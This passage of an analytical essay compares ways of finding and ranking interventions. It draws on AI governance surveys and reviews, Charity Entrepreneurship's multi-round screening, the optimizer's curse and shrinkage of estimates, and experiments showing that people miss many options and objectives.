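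Ratings probably go out of date faster than entries, because they depend on what seems achievable. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (johnswentworth, 2023) shortly after OpenAI's board removed the chief executive and lost the dispute that followed. Before the dispute, he had seen a small but real chance that companies' internal governance would matter. Afterward he saw no way for it to stop a company from building a dangerous model, though he would reconsider if OpenAI ended up with a board that could say no and get its way. For anyone who shares his view, the dispute lowers the rating of every goal that relies on companies to restrain themselves. If a survey recorded the main assumption behind each rating, researchers could repeat only the questions whose assumptions had changed.

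### Reasoning backwards instead of asking around

Wentworth's post also led to an objection to using surveys at all. A commenter asked what he thought of strategic research, including research on which intermediate goals are valuable. According to the reply, which appears to be Wentworth's own since the question was about the work he had recommended in the post, there is room for valuable work on intermediate goals, but a survey isn't the way to do it. Researchers should instead reason back from an end such as surviving AI, invite people to attack the resulting ideas, identify the main barriers, and gather thorough information about the available options. *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* gives the example of reading all the rules on AI that US federal agencies propose. The main purpose would be to discover goals and obstacles that nobody had noticed.

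Wentworth is right that rating a list doesn't add items to it. Rethink Priorities did ask respondents for additions, but the survey had only one round, so the other respondents couldn't rate them. The Delphi method deals with this by showing experts the group's first answers and then questioning them again. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used two rounds to find out where European policymakers, researchers and campaigners disagreed about the future of AI governance.

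A survey is still the right tool when a funder needs to know what people think. It can test Muehlhauser's claim that experts agreed on very little, and it can show someone that many colleagues would think their project harmful. Wentworth conceded part of this when he said that surveys can create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows what the others think and knows that the others know it too. But a survey can't show that the respondents are right. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but if most of the 107 respondents have read the same few reports, they may share a mistake that averaging would not remove.

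Each conclusion reached by backward reasoning depends on a chain of steps that other people may reject, which may be why the private work Muehlhauser described convinced so few. Wentworth's own proposal, for example, started from the need for AI companies to hold back a dangerous model even when releasing it would make money. He thought companies would learn to do this if they had to pay for the harm their products cause, so he wanted to help people sue them over present harms, such as deepfakes and false statements by chatbots.

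Commenters attacked several steps of the proposal. One compared it to holding Adobe liable when teenagers use Photoshop to forge driving licences, and predicted that legal graphics software would become useless. Wentworth answered that liability isn't a ban, because a company whose product does more good than harm can pay for the harm and still make a profit. Another commenter accepted this in principle but expected real laws to fall well short of it. A third, who worked through three hypothetical lawsuits, thought that companies should sometimes be liable for malicious tools and for autonomous systems that cause harm, but doubted that winning cases about the tools would do much to prepare the law for the autonomous systems, which people in the thread mainly feared.

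Wentworth learned from the comments on "AI liability" which step to repair, whereas an average score would have shown him only that opinions differed. A survey could collect such reasons without becoming too long. If each of 107 respondents gave the strongest objection to five randomly chosen goals, each of the 53 goals would receive about ten objections.

### One analyst's review

Rethink Priorities later commissioned Michael Dickens, who had no background in policy, to look for neglected work. He spent three months in 2025 reviewing the AI safety landscape. Some topics got an hour of his time, though he thought they could fill a doctoral thesis.

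Dickens's commission was for a broad review, but to save time he first chose two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and the welfare of animals after transformative AI arrives, and then listed projects. He left out technical research because it was better funded and people with more expertise were already looking for neglected ideas there. He preferred policy advocacy to policy research partly because, by an estimate from LinkedIn data, AI governance had three times as many researchers as advocates. He also set aside the welfare of digital minds, the misuse of AI and several other problems because he saw little chance of solving them before transformative AI arrived. He was quite uncertain about this decision and said it deserved much more attention than he had given it.

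This reverses the order that MichaelA and colleagues recommend, because Dickens ruled out most of the options before mapping them. His best projects may be the best in two areas, but he never compared them with the best alignment project. He did name what he left out and explain why, so a reader can see where to continue.

Dickens collected ideas from other people's lists, from the work of existing organisations, from what he had come across in about six months, and from his own thinking. For each idea he recorded how it was supposed to help, who was already working on it, and arguments for and against. The summary gives totals of 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations.

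| Group | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Top four | Talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI; write legislation on it; persuade AI companies to train models to be kinder to animals; develop or evaluate plans for animal welfare after transformative AI |
| Honourable mentions | Push directly for an international treaty; organise a promise by AI scientists not to build advanced AI; hold peaceful protests; produce books and videos; test which messages work; support online forums such as LessWrong |
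| Longer list (examples) | Support whistleblowers; write safety standards; demonstrate dangerous capabilities; sue OpenAI for violating its mission; send people books about AI risk |

The list is more practical than Turchin's chart because it records who is working on each idea, so a funder can see what is missing and whom to ask. For legislation, Dickens found three organisations, one of them mostly defunct, and someone who had drafted such bills told him that few people did this work and more should.

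Dickens picked the top four by judgement, with no common scoring system. He also considered whether he could see how to carry an idea out. The treaty might have been a top idea if he had known how to go about it. He expected at least one or two ideas on the longer list belonged in the top group, but couldn't tell which.

Readers can test the numbers he does use. In a toy model, he supposes that LessWrong makes each of ten kinds of AI safety work 20% better. If each kind is worth 1 point, the forum adds 2 points, while he assumes well-directed policy work is worth 5. The forum would match policy work if it improved each kind by 50%, so a reader who thinks it helps that much can see why their ranking differs from his.

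Dickens's basic case for animals is weaker. He supposes that an AI aligned with human values has a 20% chance of being bad for animals, and points out that work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety (less than 5%, according to the summary). If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to existing spending, a dollar for animals is worth at least four times as much as a dollar for AI safety. As with the funding gap in nuclear work, this advantage disappears if the money achieves less. Dickens gives a reason to expect that it will achieve less. He doubts that current training methods will work on superintelligent AI, but his proposal for kinder models relies on them.

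The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared and Dickens edited, differs slightly in emphasis from the main text. It lists demonstrations of AI's capabilities and dangers among the underfunded activities, but in the main text Dickens left them on the longer list and thought other ideas were mostly better. The summary also says that quick estimates put funding for implementing safety ideas below 10% of the funding for research, while Dickens says in the main text that he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into each.

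### One judgement or a hundred

Dickens knew that he could make weak recommendations that were easy to accept or strong ones that depended on unusual beliefs, and he leaned towards strong ones. Pooled ratings tend to favour the weak ones. Suppose 100 people rate two goals from −3 to 3. Everyone gives the first goal 1. For the second, 40 people give 3 and 60 give −1, which averages 0.6. The first goal ranks higher, although a funder who shares the minority's beliefs should think the second three times as good. But if the second goal would be hard to reverse, the 60 negative ratings are a reason to stop and find out what those people know.

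One such belief is when transformative AI will arrive. The survey's respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving within about 20 years, which leaves time for slow research or for negotiating a treaty. Dickens saw a 25–75% chance that it would arrive within five years, so he favoured projects that could produce results quickly. Because he states his forecast, readers who expect transformative AI in the 2040s can give his ranking less weight. To adjust the survey's averages in the same way, they would need to know how the ratings varied with respondents' forecasts.

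One person can also miss an objection that is common elsewhere. Dickens worried that people he respected believed advocacy about AI risk backfires by default, and he didn't understand why they thought so. A survey could have measured how widespread that belief was, and asking respondents for their reasons might have explained it.

Dickens also opposed increasing governments' general expertise in AI, a goal much like the one weeatquince had expected nobody to dispute. He thought it would probably do harm, because learning how important AI is has often led people to race to build it, but he made an exception for expertise in recognising existential risk. An average rating that combined his view with weeatquince's might be close to zero. They disagree partly about how officials behave once they understand AI better, which a funder could investigate by asking what officials did after earlier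 briefings.

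## Charity Entrepreneurship's screening of long lists

Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities in fields such as global health and animal welfare, begins with several hundred ideas and screens them in rounds, spending more time on fewer ideas in each. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, asked its experts to rate a list of AI goals only once. Charity Entrepreneurship's staff choose the ideas before recruiting founders. It is now the main programme of Ambitious Impact (AIM). Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, puts the number of charities launched since 2018 at more than 50.

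Most of these charities have nothing to do with human extinction. They make a useful comparison because their founders can often find out within a year or two whether an idea works.

### From 300 ideas to three

The table follows Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022*, the version in use for its research on health security.

| Round | Work on each idea | Ideas left | Total hours |
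|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Note it, put it in a category, drop it if it is obviously poor | 200–350 | 50 |
| Quick screen | Two separate ratings of 2–12 minutes | About 60 | 190 |
| Sorting | Half an hour each on evidence, obstacles and cost-effectiveness | About 15 | 130 |
| Short reports | 5–10 hours of research, with expert interviews | 5–10 | 150 |
| Deep research | A full report | 2–4 | 700–900 |

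Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report*, which describes the 2020 round, gives four ways to collect ideas. Researchers borrow them from other organisations, list problems and look for solutions, ask experts what is missing, and write down ideas that occur to them at odd moments. To find ideas for animals, they might search a farm health website for ways to treat sore feet in poultry, or ask which programmes for people could be adapted. These prompts are similar to the five mapping questions, but they are tied to sources a researcher can consult.

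Collecting ideas takes about 3% of the hours, including the background reading and design work that come before it. That seems very little for the step that limits all the others, although the experts and organisations who send in ideas also spend time on them.

In the quick screen, researchers also merge similar ideas and look for facts that would eliminate a whole group at once. In the sorting round, they look for trials and other evidence, ask what could stop a new charity from succeeding, and compare a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness with a benchmark. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* describes a later version, in which each team member scored the ways an idea could fail in a weighted factor model, which multiplies an idea's score on each criterion by that criterion's importance and adds the results. The researchers then interviewed at least one expert on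 each surviving idea, listed one to six considerations that might rule it out, and spent an hour and a half on each consideration.

Charity Entrepreneurship diagrams the causal chain from a charity's work to people's health only for the last 5–10 ideas. MichaelA and colleagues put causal modelling before ranking, but drawing 300 causal chains would take far too long. Charity Entrepreneurship also scores ideas one at a time, which MichaelA and colleagues advise against. This does less damage in global health than in existential risk, because a charity that tests pregnant women for syphilis doesn't depend on another that treats diarrhoea. The team wants its final recommendations to vary in type but otherwise hardly considers combinations.

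### Four five-minute methods

In 2020 Charity Entrepreneurship narrowed more than 1,000 ideas in four fields to eight. It gave each idea about 20 minutes, five for each of four methods: a cost-effectiveness estimate, a weighted factor model, expert opinion, and "informed consideration", in which a researcher reads freely and forms a judgement. Five minutes is too short to consult an expert, so the researchers asked each expert about several ideas. They used the methods in a different order in each field to see which order worked best.

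The team converted each of the four scores to a percentile before averaging them, so that extreme values wouldn't hide the differences between other ideas. In the quick cost-effectiveness scores, for example, one idea scored about 723 million, another 125,000 and another 0.3. On a scale based on standard deviations, the first score was so extreme that the other two looked almost identical. As percentiles, the three scores were 99, 95 and 16.

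Percentiles limit the effect of a very inaccurate estimate, and the team thought a five-minute estimate could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. But percentiles also favour ideas that do fairly well on everything. If the first idea had been thousands of times better than the second, a lead of four percentile points would have greatly understated the difference. This is a concern for anyone who believes, as MichaelA and colleagues do, that the best options are far better than typical ones.

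### A biosecurity idea that became a charity

In 2022 Charity Entrepreneurship looked for ideas in health security, which it defined as anything that reduces the danger of sudden public health emergencies. According to its public spreadsheet, the team listed over 200 ideas and reworked them into 150. Two or three people spent 5–15 minutes on each and kept 41. The team then narrowed these to 10–15 using longer evidence reviews, expert opinions, quick cost estimates and a scoring of likely failures. It also listed about 40 new technologies and screened them separately.

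One of the categories was antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. The idea that passed the screening was a charity to campaign for "pull" funding, in which governments guarantee a company income for bringing a valuable new antibiotic to market. Companies otherwise have little reason to develop one. ARMoR, the charity that adopted the idea, says a new drug costs 1–5 billion dollars and typically brings in 25–75 million a year over 8–12 years of exclusive rights, which is at most 900 million in total, less than the lowest estimate of the cost.

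Thompson (2023), in *CE: Announcing our 2023 Charity Ideas*, reported the results of the deep research. Using case studies, expert views and an analysis of the interested parties, the team estimated that a good campaign might raise the chance of governments adopting pull funding by about 15%. It put the cost of saving a year of healthy life (strictly, averting one disability-adjusted life year, or DALY) at 10 cents if only the charity's spending counts and 110 dollars if the governments' spending counts too, a 1,100-fold difference. The later estimates in Charity Entrepreneurship's profile of ARMoR differ much less: 90 dollars from Charity Entrepreneurship, 104 from the Center for Global Development and 220 from ARMoR itself.

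The founders changed the plan when they took it over. Charity Entrepreneurship had suggested campaigning for a bill in the US Congress, among other things. In its first assessment of countries, ARMoR favoured Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Ireland, France and India. When asked why it wasn't trying to reduce antibiotic use on farms, ARMoR replied that nobody understands well how much farm use contributes to resistance in humans, whereas people will need new drugs in any case. It expected new drugs to reach the market at least ten years after a new policy.

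The same round produced a second recommendation, closer to existential risk, for a charity to persuade universities and funders to restrict dual-use research. This is well-intended work, such as making a new pathogen to study it, that could cause harm through an accident or misuse. Thompson reported an expected toll of about 1.5 million deaths a year from pandemics caused this way, and hoped that the charity could save a million lives over 50 years, "with extremely high uncertainty". That would be little more than 1% of the 75 million deaths expected over that period, so the case depends much more on the size of the danger than on confidence in the charity.

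This idea passed every round, but that did not guarantee it a team. It needs founders with both scientific standing and policy experience, and Charity Entrepreneurship's *Preventing pandemic risks from dual-use research* still advertises for them. Finding people who could carry out the idea turned out to be a main obstacle, and a list of interventions gives little information about that.

Thompson's announcement contained six ideas: these two and four from a separate global health round, which Charity Entrepreneurship says began with more than 300. About one idea in a hundred made it through each round, as in 2020.

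### Ideas dropped too early

Charity Entrepreneurship acknowledges that its screening may drop good ideas. In its health security spreadsheet, it warns readers not to infer that a rejected idea is bad, and notes that a good idea may score low merely because somebody capable is already working on it. Kagel says the team can reconsider a rejected idea if a research partner provides new evidence. AIM now also accepts recommendations from trusted collaborators, as well as founders with their own ideas, and judges these ideas by the same criteria.

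In about half of the team's past cases, a top charity came from an idea that had looked very strong within the first hour of research, while the other ideas did better or worse than expected. These cases don't give an error rate for the quick screen, because the team does no further research on ideas it rejects after ten minutes.

In 2020 the team planned to check which five-minute method best predicted its final recommendations. This would show which methods are redundant, but the final recommendations came from longer versions of the same four methods, so a mistake shared by the short and long versions would count as a correct prediction. A better test would be to send a few randomly chosen rejected ideas into the next round. At the sorting round's hour and a half per idea, ten ideas would take 15 hours, about 1% of the whole process. If one in 50 rejections were a serious mistake, a sample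 of ten would contain no such mistake 82% of the time, so the team would have to pool results from many rounds.

### An idea kept too long

About a quarter of AIM's charities shut down within two years, and Kagel thinks the figure could be higher. She separates failures of execution, such as founders falling out, from failures of the idea. Her example of a failed idea is the Maternal Health Initiative, which grew out of a 2020 recommendation to offer women advice on contraception after they give birth.

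*Why We Shut Down*, by the charity's founders, Eustis-Guthrie and Williamson, describes what happened. Several randomised trials had found that such advice made women more likely to use contraception. In late 2023, the charity trained nearly 50 midwives and nurses at six hospitals in Ghana. It aimed for a 10% rise in contraceptive use, which would have cost about $105 per DALY, but the rise was about 3%.

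Better training might have closed some of that gap, since the most consistent hospital reached 10%. But the founders had begun to doubt the idea and reread the research. A follow-up to a major trial in Burkina Faso reported, in a single line, that the programme had not changed how many women became pregnant. A Tanzanian study also found no change, and one in Nepal found a reduction of less than 1%. Only a study in Bangladesh looked fairly promising. In the pilot, almost all the mothers were breastfeeding regularly, and three-quarters were abstaining from sex six months after the birth, so most already had some protection against pregnancy.

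Charity Entrepreneurship's model had assumed that contraception would prevent as many pregnancies after a birth as at other times. The model included every step in the causal chain, but its estimate for one step was wrong. Several rounds of screening missed this error, though the founders say that experts had also played down abstinence and breastfeeding. The charity closed and passed its money on to others.

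### What a longer list does to the choice

Even if no assumption is mistaken, the idea with the highest estimate among hundreds will usually turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and explained this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Every estimate contains some error, and the top idea's error probably made it look better than it is.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is correct on average, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

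The effect weakens as the options move apart. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. Their original article had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a faulty simulation. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% when all are equal to 73% at one unit apart and 98% at three. The curse is therefore worst when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice loses the least value.

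For a long list, suppose that the true values vary too. Let the true values and the errors be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so when an estimate is high, the true value is on average half of it.

| Ideas on the list | Highest estimate | True value of the idea chosen | True value of the best idea |
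|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A longer list makes the disappointment larger, from 1.09 with ten ideas to 1.77 with 100. It also makes the choice better by exactly as much. Someone choosing from 100 ideas with these noisy estimates does better, on average, than someone who can see the true values of ten. This is a good argument for long lists, though the gains shrink. Going from 100 ideas to 200 adds only 0.17, and less if the extra ideas are worse than the first hundred. (The gain from doubling was larger in the earlier Pareto example, which had more unequal values and no errors.)

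The table also assumes that a planner assesses 100 ideas as accurately as ten, which would take ten times as long. If the planner instead has ten days in total, each of 100 ideas gets only a tenth of a day. Assuming the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the time spent, and a full day on an idea leaves an error with a standard deviation of 1, a tenth of a day leaves one of about 3.2.

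| How the planner spends ten days | True value of the idea chosen |
|---|---|
| Ten ideas, one day each | 1.09 |
| 100 ideas, a tenth of a day each | 0.76 |
| 100 ideas, a twentieth of a day each, then one more day on each of the best five | About 1.2 |

Spreading the same effort evenly across the longer list gives a worse result than using the short one. Screening the longer list in two rounds gives a better result, even though the first round is very inaccurate, because that round only has to put good ideas in the top five more often than chance would. Charity Entrepreneurship's rounds follow the same logic.

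### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the planner would expect of such an idea before assessing it. In the example, every idea has an expected value of 0 beforehand, and the planner should halve each estimate. More generally, the planner multiplies the estimate by

*v* / (*v* + *e*)

where *v* is the variance of the true values and *e* is the variance of the error. The winning estimate of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is what the planner will get on average.

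Shrinking estimates can change the ranking when some are less reliable than others, whereas halving every estimate would leave it unchanged. Suppose a policy campaign has an estimate of 4 with an error of standard deviation 2, and a health programme has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5. Shrinking multiplies the first estimate by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, so the campaign falls to 0.8 and the programme to 1.6. Percentile scoring is a cruder way to reduce the influence of extreme estimates, because it treats every five-minute calculation as equally doubtful.

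The planner still has to find *v* and *e*. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the spread of true values from the list itself. If the estimates have a variance of 2 and errors account for 1, real differences account for the other 1. Charity Entrepreneurship's two separate ratings could help measure the errors, because the more the raters disagree, the larger their errors must be. But this misses any mistake that both raters make. If half the error variance were shared, the planner would measure an error variance of 0.5, attribute 1.5 to real differences, and cut the estimates by a quarter when they should be halved. The assumption about pregnancy was probably a shared mistake, since it was conventional wisdom.

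New data avoid the problem because the luck that made an idea win doesn't affect an independent test. A commenter made a similar point under Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023), which claimed that 40% of its charities matched or beat the strongest in their fields. The commenter asked whether this was circular, since the organisation picks ideas it rates highly and then rates the results. A user called Joey agreed that this was a real concern and favoured outside evaluators. The commenter replied that outsiders would probably draw on the same research. The pilot in Ghana was valuable because it added new evidence to that research.

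### Where existential risk is harder

Someone could screen interventions against existential risk in the same way. The rounds need only a list and some time, and lists of the right length exist. *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, for example, selects from about 300 ideas, though it gives little reasoning for its selection. But several other things that make Charity Entrepreneurship's results trustworthy are weaker in this field.

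The largest difference is in feedback. The Maternal Health Initiative measured contraceptive use six weeks after its training. A charity that works to restrict dual-use research can soon tell whether universities adopt its guidelines, but not whether it has prevented a pandemic. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2%, or 1% if the charity's work is effective. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 82% in the first case and 90% in the second. Someone who initially thought the work was 50% likely to be effective would, after ten years without a catastrophe, think it about 53% likely.

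Shrinking is also harder for plans against extinction. A planner in global health can judge from hundreds of earlier programmes how much a typical one achieves, but a planner working on extinction has no past results from which to estimate *v*. If *e* is 1, a planner who thinks *v* is 1 will halve the estimates, while one who thinks it is 0.25 will cut them by 80%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) found that its version of shrinking reduced bias more than existing methods in tests at Meta, but a technology company can run experiments that a planner working on extinction cannot.

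Outcomes are also harder to compare. DALYs put syphilis and diarrhoea on one scale, if only roughly. In its health security round, Charity Entrepreneurship used the expected number of lives saved over the next 50 years. It thought this would fit reasonably well with preventing existential risk, because the worst pandemics account for so much of the expected harm. It noted that the two aims would still sometimes diverge, since its metric favoured work on antimicrobial resistance but not refuges. A refuge for a few thousand people saves almost nobody in an ordinary pandemic, but it might be all that matters in one that kills everyone else. A planner who borrowed the metric along with the method could therefore reject every refuge in the first 15 minutes of screening.

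Only some work on existential risk can be tested in small pilots. One university could try out rules for dangerous research, and one country could test a way to track AI chips. A worldwide moratorium can't be tested the way a pilot in six hospitals in Ghana can test a health program, because a trial that leaves most countries free to continue doesn't show whether all of them would stop.

Failure can also do more harm in work on existential risk. AIM can accept that a quarter of its charities will close, because a failed one mostly uses up a modest grant and its founders' time. The experts whom Charity Entrepreneurship consulted on dual-use research warned that a campaign could spread dangerous information, drive the research to other countries or make the issue partisan, and closing the charity would not reverse any of these effects.

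## Experiments on how many options people miss

Charity Entrepreneurship can't count the good ideas that nobody put on its list. Psychologists have come closer to such a count by choosing subjects for which somebody can draw up a fuller list, such as the reasons a car won't start or what a student wants from a business school. They then compare that list with what people notice unaided.

### Removing branches from a fault tree

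*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how the layout of a fault tree affects people's judgements, using the event "a car fails to start". *Facts vs. Fears*, a chapter by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the main experiment again. College students looked at a diagram of causes and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each one accounted for. One group saw six named causes and a category called "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named causes and the same category. The instructions warned every group that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

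Cars still fail for the same reasons after a branch is deleted from the diagram, so the failures it covered should be counted under "all other problems". The table shows what happened when the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The figures in the last column are approximate because they are based on the statement that the estimate for "all other problems" only doubled.

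| Cause | Full tree | Pruned tree, if people adjusted fully | Pruned tree, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 53 | 53 | about 84 |
| Starting system, ignition system and mischief | 39 | (not shown) | (not shown) |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | about 16 |

The students with the pruned tree should have moved 39 failures to "all other problems", but they moved about eight and attributed the other 31 to the causes still listed.

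This comparison uses another group's estimates rather than repair records, so the students who saw the full tree may also have been wrong about cars. But the two groups can't both have been right about the battery, the fuel system and the engine, and they differed only in which diagram they saw.

Slovic and colleagues got the same result in a second experiment. People who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely, so an incomplete map of a danger may make the danger seem smaller. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were.

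### Three explanations for the result

Slovic and colleagues summed up their explanation as "out of sight, out of mind". Their diagram made some causes much easier to think of than others. Turchin hoped his chart would counter this availability bias.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people instead start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. Each category would start at about 14% when there are seven and 25% when there are four. The estimate for "all other problems" would then grow by a factor of 1.75 just because the diagram has fewer categories, which is close to the doubling in the car experiment. Fox and Clemen found that this bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence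 in Judgment* reports that, with pruned fault trees, people with more knowledge were also less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

A third possibility is that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by varying how credible the cover story was.

The explanations matter to a planner because each calls for a different remedy. If people have forgotten the missing causes, asking them to think of more should help. If they spread their estimates too evenly, dividing the problem in several ways and comparing the totals should help. That check would have caught the trouble with Turchin's estimates for his plans. If they trust the diagram too much, its author could mark it clearly as a draft, though a mild version of this remedy, the warning in the car experiment, wasn't enough.

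### Objectives that people recognise but don't list

The car experiment tested whether people allow for gaps in somebody else's list, while Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, looked for gaps in people's own lists. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision, such as which school to attend. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and matched these to what they had written. Any ticked objective without a match counted as missed.

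| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (executives studying at weekends) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People missed slightly more than half of their own objectives in each study. Those choosing an internship had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people. They were also making the decision at the time, so they had good reason to do the task well.

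The objectives people missed were often important to them. Among the full-time students, 10% had missed the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. The executives ranked their objectives a week after the exercise, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In that group, 35% had missed their top objective. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students choosing an internship rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4.

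One objection is that people will tick almost anything reasonable on a long list. Bond and colleagues reply that the participants were anonymous and that people who ticked objectives just to look thorough wouldn't have rated them so highly. They also had the students rate an invented objective, mentoring other employees, along with the internship objectives, and it scored only 2.9. This shows that the students were paying attention, but not how readily they ticked objectives, because the invented one wasn't on the master list. Including several irrelevant objectives on that list would have been a better test.

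The count of missed objectives also depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list has separate entries for improving one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers, and working at a respected company. A student who wrote "helps my career" could match that to all three, but one who matched it only to the first would be counted as missing the other two. Other students lowered the count by matching very generously. One matched having colleagues from many cultures and disciplines to meeting senior managers. The exact share of missed objectives is therefore uncertain, though it would be small only if there had been a great deal of double counting.

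Laziness is a poor explanation. Students who wrote short lists out of laziness should have recognised more objectives afterwards than students who wrote long ones, but Bond and colleagues found no such pattern.

### Twelve executives at Seagate

One of the three researchers, Ralph Keeney, had seen the same thing in a company. In 1995 he began helping Seagate, a disc drive maker, set objectives for a new software business assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent them their lists to correct. The combined lists contained 39 objectives, which the group agreed were the business's aims. On average, each executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half.

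One can also use the interviews to estimate how much the combined list still lacked. In the 2008 paper's table, just three of the 39 objectives came from only one executive. On average, then, each executive added a quarter of an objective that the other 11 had missed, and a thirteenth would probably have added about as little. If 20 of the 39 had come from only one person, there would have been good reason to keep interviewing.

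Planners could use this check on a list of interventions, and would only need to record who suggested what. But it only measures what similar people would add. All 12 executives worked for the same company and answered the same interviewer's prompts, so the check couldn't detect an objective that only a customer or a competitor would have mentioned.

### Getting people to add more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for remedies in a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They began by asking students why they had overlooked many of their own objectives for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough, and 49% said they had focused on too few aspects of the decision.

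The largest experiment tested both explanations. In it, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, and each then received one of six requests to continue. Five of the requests began with a message that people typically list less than half of their important objectives at first and that most can find more with a little effort.

| Request | People who added anything | Average number added |
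|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed (no message) | 20% | 0.6 |
| Message, then add any more | 88% | 2.8 |
| Message, then add at least three | 87% | 3.1 |
| Message, then add at least six | 94% | 3.9 |
| Message, then add at least nine | 87% | 4.9 |
| Message, then add any more under four headings | 81% | 3.6 |

The top row is the best evidence that an incomplete list can look complete. Four in five of those students checked their list for gaps and added nothing. The researchers assigned the requests at random, so this group had as much to add as the others, and nearly nine in ten of the students who were told they had probably missed a lot added something. The added objectives were also about as important as the original ones, with an average rating of 7.2 out of 9 compared with 7.3.

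A high target helped even though most people fell short of it. Bond and colleagues recommend asking people to double the length of their list. A planner who has thought of 20 ways to prevent an engineered pandemic could aim for 40, and would probably do better than one who only reread the 20.

The four headings made less difference. Students who had them added 3.6 objectives, compared with 2.8 for students who had the same message without headings, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, headings seemed to help a great deal, but those students were also making a second attempt, which helps by itself.

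Bond and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people think too narrowly as well as stopping too soon. Part of their evidence came from reanalysing the 2008 studies. They divided each master list into four categories and, for each person, ranked the categories by how many objectives that person had listed unaided. The 62 full-time students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. In a model in which categories made no difference, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

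This comparison is flawed because one category will usually end up fuller than the others by luck. Suppose that someone has 14 relevant objectives, in categories of four, four, three and three, and thinks of six of them at random. On average, the fullest category will contain 2.5 of the six and the emptiest 0.6. Bond and colleagues found almost the same figures, so their reanalysis is no evidence of narrow thinking. The students' explanations still suggest narrow thinking, but the experiments show more clearly that people stop too soon.

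That is mildly discouraging for the mapping questions that MichaelA and colleagues propose, which are meant to get people to consider unfamiliar kinds of options. The questions may still work, but some of the benefit could come just from answering five questions instead of one.

### Why examples can get in the way

Another experiment in the 2010 paper suggests that starting from an existing list can limit what people think of. Students choosing a business school began with blank lines, with category headings, or with four sample objectives "to get you started". After allowing for the four samples, the students who received them listed about 10.5 objectives, not reliably more than the 9.2 from students who started with nothing. When they saw the master list, they had also missed more relevant objectives (10.8 compared with 7.9). The samples were all about the school's reputation, its ranking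 and its teaching staff or courses, and may have kept students thinking about those things. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

The master lists helped participants a great deal, so the lesson is about when to look at other people's lists. Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list first, try to double it, and only then look at anyone else's. Members of a group should do the same before they meet. This supports the suspicion of the commenter in Turchin's contest who thought about the problem before reading the chart. It also gives planners a reason to write their own list before asking a language model for one, since the model's suggestions could have the same effect as the four samples.

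### From objectives to actions

A map of interventions is mostly a list of options. Objectives are standards for judging options, but they can also prompt people to think of new ones. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) examines this use of objectives. In biosecurity, for example, "notice outbreaks early" might lead a planner to sewage testing, and "keep essential workers healthy" to a stockpile of masks. Neither is an obvious extension of funding doctorates. A planner who has missed half the objectives will also miss the options those objectives would have suggested.

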